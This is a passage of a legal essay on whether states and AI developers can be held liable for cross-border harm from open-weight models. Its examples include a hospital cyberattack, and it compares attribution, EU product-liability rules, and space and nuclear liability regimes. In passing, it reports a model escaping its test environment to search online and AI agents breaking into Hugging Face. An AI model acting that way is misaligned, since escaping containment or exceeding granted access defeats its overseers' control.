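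Moonshot's investors include the private companies Alibaba and Tencent, and the state-owned phone company China Mobile joined a funding round of more than $2 billion in May. Moonshot moved its legal home to mainland China to meet regulators' conditions for a stock market listing in Hong Kong. Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* adds that this meant unwinding an overseas holding company. The Beijing Municipal Government publicised Kimi K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*.

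These facts show that officials influenced the company's structure and welcomed its success. Under Article 8, B would need evidence about the decision to publish. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that even a state-owned company's conduct is not attributed to the state unless the state used its ownership or control to bring about the particular result. In *Jan de Nul v Egypt* (2008), a dispute over dredging in the Suez Canal, the arbitrators required state control over both the body in general and the specific act. The arbitrators in *Bayindir v Pakistan* (2009) attributed a public agency's decision to end a motorway contract to Pakistan, largely because the government had expressly cleared it.

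DeepSeek has a closer link to the state than Moonshot does. China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China's AI IPO Rush* (2026) reports that a state-backed investment fund received voting rights in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, while the commercial investors received none. B would still have to show that the fund used its votes to get a model released. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to help the intelligence services, but this gives the state only potential control over a release, which was not enough in *Nicaragua*.

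Licensing could matter more because of *Bayindir*. If officials had examined K3.1 Pro and told Moonshot to publish it, B could argue that the release was China's. But if officials grant licences automatically, they make no decision about the particular model. Industrial policy is even weaker evidence of state direction. China's government promotes open-source AI, and so does the American AI Action Plan of July 2025. Bpifrance, a French public investment bank, owns shares in Mistral, which also publishes weights. That shareholding does not show that France directs each Mistral release.

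Some open models come from state bodies. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, is part of Abu Dhabi's government research programme, and two Swiss federal universities released a model called Apertus in 2025. Attribution would probably succeed for those releases, but B would still have to show that publishing the model broke an obligation. The most likely one is the duty to prevent, which A owes whether the developer is a ministry or a private company, so attribution would help B less than it might expect.

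### What A knew and what it could require

The release in version two took place publicly in A, which could have regulated it. Foreseeability is therefore the easiest link for B to establish. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the British and American government institutes ran before K3's weights were public. TechInformed reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. However, K3 was well behind the best closed models. It failed all 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, while the strongest models succeeded on about 20.

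The Decoder reports that the British institute estimates open models are four to seven months behind closed ones and warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". So a government that knows what closed models can do today has a fair idea of what anyone will be able to download next year.

China cannot easily claim that it did not know of the risk. Moonshot published the 81% score twelve days before the weights. On 16 October, a week before the launch, the commerce ministry proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that help to find software flaws. Its spokesperson warned in an interview published in Chinese by Xinhua (2026) that such technology could endanger humanity's common security if malicious groups obtained it. B could cite these statements as evidence of what China knew, whereas in *Corfu Channel* Britain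 had to prove Albania's knowledge indirectly, from what lookouts could have seen on a moonless night.

The same proposal shows how a home state can regulate AI exports without doing much about open weights. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), the draft covers large-model technology that meets any of several tests, one of which is having at least 2 trillion parameters. K3.1 Pro exceeds that. Installing such a model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export, while selling access over the internet would not. Publishing the weights would also count as an export, but the spokesperson said it would receive an automatic licence. Officials would therefore scrutinise a transfer to a single foreign company more closely than a public release.

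That makes sense if the purpose is to protect China's technological lead without discouraging open-source development. As a safety measure it is weak, except perhaps for the ban on malware technology, and it is unclear whether that ban would cover a general-purpose model that writes working attacks. A temporary rule already requires companies to register some transfers in advance, including licences for use abroad. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) asks who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose. A company that publishes weights can't answer those questions. None of the reports on K3.1 Pro mentions a registration.

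### Strangers and substitutes

After the developer releases the model, one person may download it, another may remove its safeguards and post the altered copy, and a criminal may use that copy against the hospital. Each makes a free choice that the developer cannot see. In negligence law, the family would have to show that the developer owed a duty to guard against this kind of crime. They could no longer argue, as in *Dorset Yacht*, that the defendant was supposed to be supervising the wrongdoer.

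Mexico has tried to make foreign companies pay for what criminals did with their products. In 2021 it sued American gunmakers over weapons that traffickers had bought from dealers and taken to Mexican drug cartels. One appeals court found that the link between the gunmakers and the harm was not too remote. In 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the case because an American statute protects gunmakers and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they helped dealers break the law. Knowing that some dealers sold to traffickers was not enough. No comparable statute protects AI developers, so a court would have to decide the question of duty that the Supreme Court avoided. The case still suggests that judges will require more than a developer's general knowledge that some users are criminals.

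The developer would also argue that the release made no difference, since the criminal could have downloaded another model. Moonshot could cite DeepSeek's higher score. The ICJ gave a good answer to a similar argument from states about climate change, but that answer only partly applies here. Every country's emissions add to the warming, whereas open models are substitutes for one another, so the tenth model that can break into a hospital may add nothing to the danger. The argument is much weaker for the developer that first publishes a model with that ability, because the criminal had no equivalent.

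The argument that the criminal could have used a substitute is less convincing when A makes it. If A were China and the substitute were DeepSeek's model, a diligent A would have supervised both releases, so it could hardly excuse its failure to supervise one by pointing to its failure to supervise the other. A would have to show that the criminal would have used a model from another country, or a closed model whose developer failed to notice the misuse. Both are possible, but naming a rival model would no longer be enough.

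### Proving which model it was

These arguments assume that the family knows which model the criminal used. In version one, the developer's logs would show this. In version two, there may be no logs, and because the police never identified the criminal, they have no computer to examine. Code left on the hospital's network rarely shows which model wrote it. If the criminal rented servers or used a hosting company, the provider's records might help, but someone would have to find the provider before it deleted them.

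Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules for claimants who cannot say which of several defendants injured them. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a woman sue manufacturers of a drug that her mother had taken in pregnancy, and made each liable according to its share of the market. The drugs were interchangeable and sales figures existed, whereas open models differ in ability and nobody counts how often people use them. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords let workers with an asbestos cancer recover from any employer that had wrongly increased their risk. English judges have kept that exception narrow, and to use it the family would first have to prove that publishing the model was careless.

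*Corfu Channel* would not help much either. Britain could rely on inferences there because Albania controlled the direct evidence, but in version two neither A nor the developer has the direct evidence. A judge might draw inferences against A if it refused to hand over its safety assessment, but that assessment would show only what A knew about the model, not whether the criminal used it.

### Whom the family could sue

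The criminal is unknown, and anyone who altered the model and passed it on may be just as hard to find. That person would be a better defendant than the original developer because they removed the safeguards on purpose. A hosting company that ignored signs of hacking would be a better defendant still. If an agent caused the harm, as in version three, the family could sue whoever was running the downloaded model. Developers know that open models can misbehave in this way, since K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look for answers online.

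That leaves the developer. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company is the clearer defendant, and the foreign developer's responsibility is unsettled. The hospital family has no such local company to sue. If the developer were Moonshot, Chinese courts might not enforce B's judgment, since they require reciprocity when there is no treaty. The family could more easily collect from money that customers in B owe Moonshot for its hosted service.

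### The EU's open-source exclusions

The EU's new product liability directive removes the need to prove carelessness, but it would not help the family even if B were an EU country. It covers only products released after 9 December 2026, and K3.1 Pro came out five weeks earlier. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which will matter for K3.1 Pro's successors.

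A volunteer who posts a small model on a website is clearly protected, but a company like Moonshot probably is not. The preamble to the directive treats software as commercial when people pay for it with money or, in most cases, with personal data. Although Moonshot gives the weights away, the directive recognises that a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it. *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reports that Moonshot has annual recurring revenue of $300 million. The family would argue that the free model advertises the paid service, but no court has decided whether that is enough to make the release commercial.

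The company might also fail the first half of the test. Open-source software is software that people may freely use, change and pass on. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, K3 came with a restrictive licence, and K3.1 Pro has its own licence rather than a standard open-source one.

Even if the family won this point, the developer could argue that the model was safe when published and became defective only when someone else removed the safeguards. The family would answer that a model is defective from the start if its maker knows that others can easily remove its safeguards. That seems right for a model with serious hacking abilities, but less so for one that can do little harm without its safeguards. A business that builds an excluded open-source model into its own product is liable for the model's defects, so Tran's chatbot company could not blame the volunteer who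 wrote the software.

The AI Act's open-source exemption depends on a model's capability rather than on whether its release is commercial. Developers of open-source general-purpose models are exempt from some duties, mainly those to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A model of K3.1 Pro's size has almost certainly passed that threshold. Its developer must test it and reduce serious risks whatever the licence, at least if it offers the model in the EU. The Act's preamble counts direct download as a way of offering a model there.

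The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a dangerous model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal would not affect copies that people already have, and the preamble notes that compliance may be harder to achieve after an open-source release. The Commission's useful power is therefore to ask to see the tests before the model is published.

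### The care owed on the day of release

A home state that restricted every open release would also do harm abroad. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody else inspects. According to a headline in Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu helped repair the flaws after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A hospital in B can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records abroad. It can also keep using the model if the developer goes bankrupt or A's government tells the developer to stop serving foreigners.

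A diligent state may take these benefits into account. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention, states should weigh an activity's social, economic and technical advantages against the harm it may do to others. Much of the benefit of open models goes to countries that could not build their own, which makes the balance fairer than it was for the Trail smelter, whose fumes drifted into the United States while the profits stayed in Canada.

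The fact that nobody can reverse a release is a strong argument for stricter duties. In its 1997 judgment on dams on the Danube, the ICJ said that protecting the environment requires vigilance and prevention because the damage is often irreversible and compensation has limits. Both reasons apply to open weights, where the family may never find out whom to sue. If a developer and its home state cannot act after publication, they have to take beforehand the care they would otherwise have taken over months or years.

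A state can reasonably require more of an open release than a closed one, though examining only open models would be inconsistent, since the July incidents showed that closed models are also dangerous. It could require the developer to test the model without its safeguards, because some users will remove them. It could also have outside experts examine the model while only the developer is running it, and compare its hacking skills with those of open models that people can already download. Moonshot did some of this voluntarily by removing training data and publishing the result. But twelve days gave outsiders little time to test the model, and nothing suggests that China's government required any testing of its hacking skills.

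If A had done none of this, B could plausibly argue that A breached its duty on the day of release, provided that the duty covers digital harm. B would not have to show which model the criminal used, because a state can be in breach without causing damage. B would need that proof only to claim compensation, and that claim would probably fail, as Bosnia's did. A finding of breach would still oblige A to supervise its developers' later releases, which it could do before anyone downloaded them.

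## Cosmos 954 and the space treaties: states that answer for private launches

To get compensation from A for the hospital attack, B has so far had to prove that A did too little and that more care would have saved the patient. Space law removes both requirements. If a rocket or satellite causes damage on the ground, the state that launched it must pay, however careful it was and even if a private company owned the object. The best-known claim under these rules arose when a Soviet satellite fell on Canada.

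### The satellite over Canada

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a satellite powered by a small nuclear reactor, on 18 September 1977. On 24 January 1978 it broke up over Canada and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, and some were radioactive enough to kill. The Japanese space agency's page *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) reproduces Canada's claim and the agreement that ended it.

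The Soviet government had not warned Canada. That day, its ambassador said parts of the satellite might come down near the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, and would cause only "insignificant local pollution". Canadian officials urgently questioned the Soviets about the reactor for weeks, but the Soviet embassy gave its main answers only in March and May. The search and clean-up lasted until October and cost about C$14 million.

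Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out costs such as the wages of staff it would have paid anyway. It presented the claim on 23 January 1979, one day before the one-year deadline in the 1972 Liability Convention, the treaty on damage from space objects. The debris had not hurt anyone or hit a building, so Canada argued that radioactive material had damaged property by making land unfit for use. It also argued that the satellite had violated its sovereignty, and that liability without fault for very dangerous activities had become a general principle of law.

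In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, half the claim and about a fifth of the total cost. The agreement does not mention the Convention or admit liability, so its value as a precedent is uncertain. The International Trade Centre's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* treats the case as the Convention's only application up to 2005, but *The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice* concludes that the settlement bypassed the Convention. B would like to use Canada's argument about dangerous activities, but the Soviet Union did not accept it in the settlement and no international court has adopted it since. *After the Fall*, a McGill Law Journal article, doubts that Canada could bring claims under general international law, because the Convention already covered the accident.

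Still, Canada received money just over three years after the crash without having to show that anyone had been careless, whereas Bosnia's case against Serbia took fourteen years and brought no money.

### Private companies in orbit

Cosmos 954 belonged to the Soviet state, but the space treaties also cover private companies. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for their "national activities" in space, whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. States must also authorise and continuously supervise private activities.

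On one reading, Article VI makes a company's conduct in space count as the state's own, which would be an exception to the ordinary rules on attribution. On a narrower reading, the state must only ensure that its companies comply with the treaty. Even then, an equivalent rule for AI would put B in a much better position. If A had never licensed or supervised the company, B could point to a clear breach without having to argue about what a careful state would have done.

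The Liability Convention goes further, because the injured state does not have to prove any breach. A "launching state" is absolutely liable, with no upper limit, for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. For damage to another object in space, it is liable only if it was at fault. A state is a launching state if it launches the object, pays another state to launch it, or provides the territory or the launch site. If several states qualify, the victim's state can claim the full amount from any of them.

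In February 2025, parts of a rocket from the American company SpaceX fell in Poland. If they had injured someone, Poland could have claimed compensation from the United States without having to show that American regulators had been careless. To protect itself, the US government requires companies with launch licences to insure against damage to others, up to $500 million. The government also agrees to cover much of any larger claim if Congress provides the money.

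If the same rules applied to AI models, B would have to prove only that the company's model caused the patient's death. The criminal's involvement would not obviously excuse A, because the Convention has no exception for damage caused by a stranger, such as a hacker who crashes a satellite. It does excuse a launching state to the extent that the victims or their government caused the damage on purpose or through gross negligence, so A might argue that the hospital was grossly negligent in failing to secure its network. If a subsidiary ran the model from a data centre in a third country, B could claim against both that country and A.

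The family could not bring a claim themselves, because only states can claim under the Convention. B could claim for them without first going through A's courts. If the two governments failed to agree within a year, either could ask for a claims commission, but its decision would be binding only if both had agreed to that.

### Making the operator pay

Governments chose a different design for nuclear power. Tran, whose 2026 paper compares ways of paying for cross-border harm, explains that American companies hesitated to build reactors because an accident could cost more than they or their insurers could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a federal guarantee. Reactor owners have since taken over most of the government's share. Each owner insures its own plants, and all must contribute to a pool if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Together,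 the insurance and the pool provide about $16 billion.

Two international conventions, agreed in Paris in 1960 and Vienna in 1963, make the operator of a nuclear plant liable without proof of fault, even after a terrorist attack. Victims normally claim only from the operator, not from the company that designed or supplied the reactor, a rule lawyers call "channelling". Under the current Paris rules and a supplementary treaty, the operator's insurance or other security provides at least €700 million, the plant's home state adds €500 million from public funds, and member states together add another €300 million. Claims generally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened. People have thirty years to claim for injuries, because radiation can take decades to make someone ill, and ten years to claim for property damage.

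These rules protect people only if both their own state and the plant's home state have joined. The Soviet Union had joined neither convention when its Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid other countries nothing for the fallout. The two conventions were also separate until a 1988 protocol linked them. Tran notes that China remains outside both.

Under a nuclear-style rule, the family in the hospital case could claim from the AI company without proving carelessness. The company could not use the criminal's attack as a defence, just as a reactor operator could not use a terrorist's. However, the family would normally have to sue in the country where the accident happened. A reactor accident happens at the reactor, but it is less clear whether an AI attack happens on the servers in A or in the hospital in B.

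The International Law Commission recommended a similar approach for dangerous activities in general. Under its 2006 principles on allocating loss, states should ensure "prompt and adequate compensation" for victims in other countries. They should make the operator liable without proof of fault, require insurance where appropriate, and make sure more money is available if that is not enough. Foreign victims should be able to use a state's courts on the same terms as its own people. The principles are not binding and, like the Commission's 2001 articles on prevention, cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences.

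The principles also define the operator as whoever controls the activity when the accident happens. That is plausibly the company in versions one and three of the hospital case, but it is the criminal in version two. However, they allow states to make someone else liable "where appropriate", which could include the developer.

### Proposals for AI

Proposals for AI have borrowed more from nuclear power than from space. Tran considers strict liability, channelling, collective compensation funds and risk-sharing between states, and expects a workable system to need several of these. Strict liability suits AI because victims can rarely see inside a model to prove what went wrong. Channelling liability to one designated payer would spare them from working out which of several companies in a supply chain was at fault. A fund could pay for harm that nobody can trace to a particular company. Tran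 does not propose a specific institution because the political obstacles are large.

Others have made narrower proposals. According to Tran, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called in November 2025 for governments to make AI companies buy nuclear-style insurance. In a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Cristian Trout proposed that developers of the most advanced models carry limited, strict and exclusive liability for events that cause catastrophic losses or could easily have done so. Developers would have to insure against this liability, and Trout expects insurers to study the risks and press for safer practices. The scheme would probably not help the hospital family, since one death is not a catastrophe in this sense, but it could matter a great deal if the same attack closed hospitals across B.

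The nuclear rules work partly because the operator is a large company that controls the plant. In AI, the business closest to the harm may be a small firm that built a product on someone else's model, and Tran doubts that such firms could bear the cost. Making the developer pay would solve that problem, but the developer would then be liable for changes that it did not make and could not prevent. Germany and Austria made a related objection to the Paris Convention, that putting all the liability on operators lets other negligent companies escape it. For a hosted model, the developer still seems the right party to pay, because it runs the service and can buy insurance. For an open model, the developer may be the only party that the family can find.

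Using public money to compensate victims is harder to justify for AI than for vaccines. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an international programme compensated people in poorer countries for serious vaccine injuries without requiring proof of fault, including in places with weak courts. The public had a direct interest in rapid vaccination. Tran argues that using taxpayers' money to cover AI companies' liabilities would let the companies keep the profits while the public paid for the losses, and might make them less careful. A fund that developers paid for, like the American reactor pool, would largely avoid this objection.

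A fund like that could also help in version two. In Britain, a body financed by motor insurers compensates people injured by untraced hit-and-run drivers. Similarly, the family would have to show that the criminal had used some AI model, but not whose. The developers would object that careful companies were paying for careless ones, as careful British drivers do through their premiums. The fund could reduce this unfairness by charging more for riskier releases.

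### Few rockets, many models

Rockets reach orbit a few hundred times a year. Companies need a licence to launch, governments report the objects they launch to the United Nations, and radar can follow those objects. When Canada recovered the debris of Cosmos 954, one fragment carried Cyrillic writing and Soviet officials confirmed where it came from. Tracing an attack to a particular AI model is hard by comparison, because Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, many of them altered copies of others.

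The Liability Convention covers death, injury and damage to property, but AI also does many other kinds of harm, such as damage to reputation. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. If states were strictly liable for every false statement by a chatbot, they would in effect insure an entire industry against its ordinary mistakes, and diplomats would spend their time on complaints that belong in local courts.

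A rule for AI would therefore have to be much narrower, and could cover only the most capable models and only death, injury and serious physical or digital damage. Few companies can train such models, and the data centres they need are hard to hide, so governments could license and register this work roughly as they do launches. The rule would work best for hosted models, because a state cannot continuously supervise every copy of an open-weight model. The space rules make a launching state permanently liable, even if the company later sells its satellite to a foreign buyer. But that buyer is known and usually needs a licence too, unlike most people who download a model.

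The politics of the 1960s also made the space rules easier to agree on. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to allow private companies, one of which had its Telstar communications satellite in orbit by 1962. Article VI was a compromise that let companies take part if their governments answered for them. This added little to governments' responsibilities at the time, because they carried out almost all launches themselves. Accidents on the ground were rare, and a falling satellite could land on the territory of either superpower.

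AI companies were already rich and influential before anyone proposed a rule like the one in the space treaties, which makes states answer for private launches. A state's promise to pay for harm from its companies' AI products would be expensive from the start, and the United States does not accept that general international law requires due diligence in cyberspace. Tran thinks the rivalry between the United States and China makes any agreement on liability harder, since each may prefer to leave other countries with the costs.

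One reason to be less pessimistic is that criminals can use Chinese models against American hospitals and American models against Chinese ones, so both countries may find themselves in B's position. A limited agreement between them, covering attacks on hospitals or power grids for example, would be more like the bargain of the 1960s than a worldwide scheme would. I know of no sign that either government is considering such an agreement.

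### The draft treaty on business and human rights

States are negotiating a broader treaty that would also cover AI companies. In June 2014 the UN Human Rights Council voted to begin work on binding rules for transnational companies. *A Binding Treaty on Business and Human Rights*, from the Portuguese research centre NOVA BHRE, describes the aim as turning the voluntary UN Guiding Principles into binding obligations.

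Unlike the space rules, the proposed treaty on business and human rights would not make a home state pay for its companies' wrongs. A 2021 draft would have required each state to regulate companies under its jurisdiction, make them check for human rights risks, and hold them liable for abuses. Victims could have sued in the company's home courts, which would have had to avoid using *forum non conveniens* to turn them away. Negotiators have since revised the text. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Intergovt working group on binding treaty second intersessional consultation scheduled* (2025) lists prevention, legal liability, jurisdiction and applicable law among the articles they were still discussing.

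The rule on courts would help the hospital family most. The villagers of Bil'in lost on *forum non conveniens*, and OpenAI is relying on it against the Tumbler Ridge families. The family would still have to prove their case against the company. B could also cite a treaty obligation if A had no law on dangerous models.

According to Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations* (2026), 35 states attended talks on the treaty in May. Palestine, Colombia and Mexico wanted broader protection for victims, while Japan, Saudi Arabia and Russia wanted narrower rules. States also disagreed over whether the treaty should cover all businesses or only transnational ones, which hardly matters to the hospital family because the AI company sells across borders. Some states also resisted mentioning the ICJ's climate opinion.

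Most of the leading AI home states have been reluctant. The United States, Britain and France voted against starting the talks in 2014, though China voted in favour. In February 2025 the United States stopped taking part in the Human Rights Council, which oversees the negotiations. Südwind complains in *UN-Verhandlungen zu Wirtschaft und Menschenrechten* (2026) that Austria has never spoken in them. CIDSE (2026), a network of Catholic development organisations, considers the participation of the EU and its members crucial. Both groups are campaigning for the treaty, but they are right that its value depends on which states join.

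The negotiators met again in Geneva from 12 to 16 October 2026. Huruy (2026), in *Un tribunal pour les multinationales*, reports that the idea of an international tribunal for transnational companies entered the talks and is gaining support. Such a court could hear a case against an AI company, which the ICJ cannot do. But states would have to create it and agree to enforce its judgments, and several are still trying to narrow the treaty.

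ESCR-Net's *UN Treaty on Business and Human Rights* (2026) reports that the chair plans to prepare a revised draft in 2027, and Franciscans International describes a general expectation that the process may end that year. The finished treaty would bind only the states that ratified it. If France ratified it, the family could use its rules in a French court against Mistral, but it would not help them in an American court against OpenAI unless the United States ratified it too.
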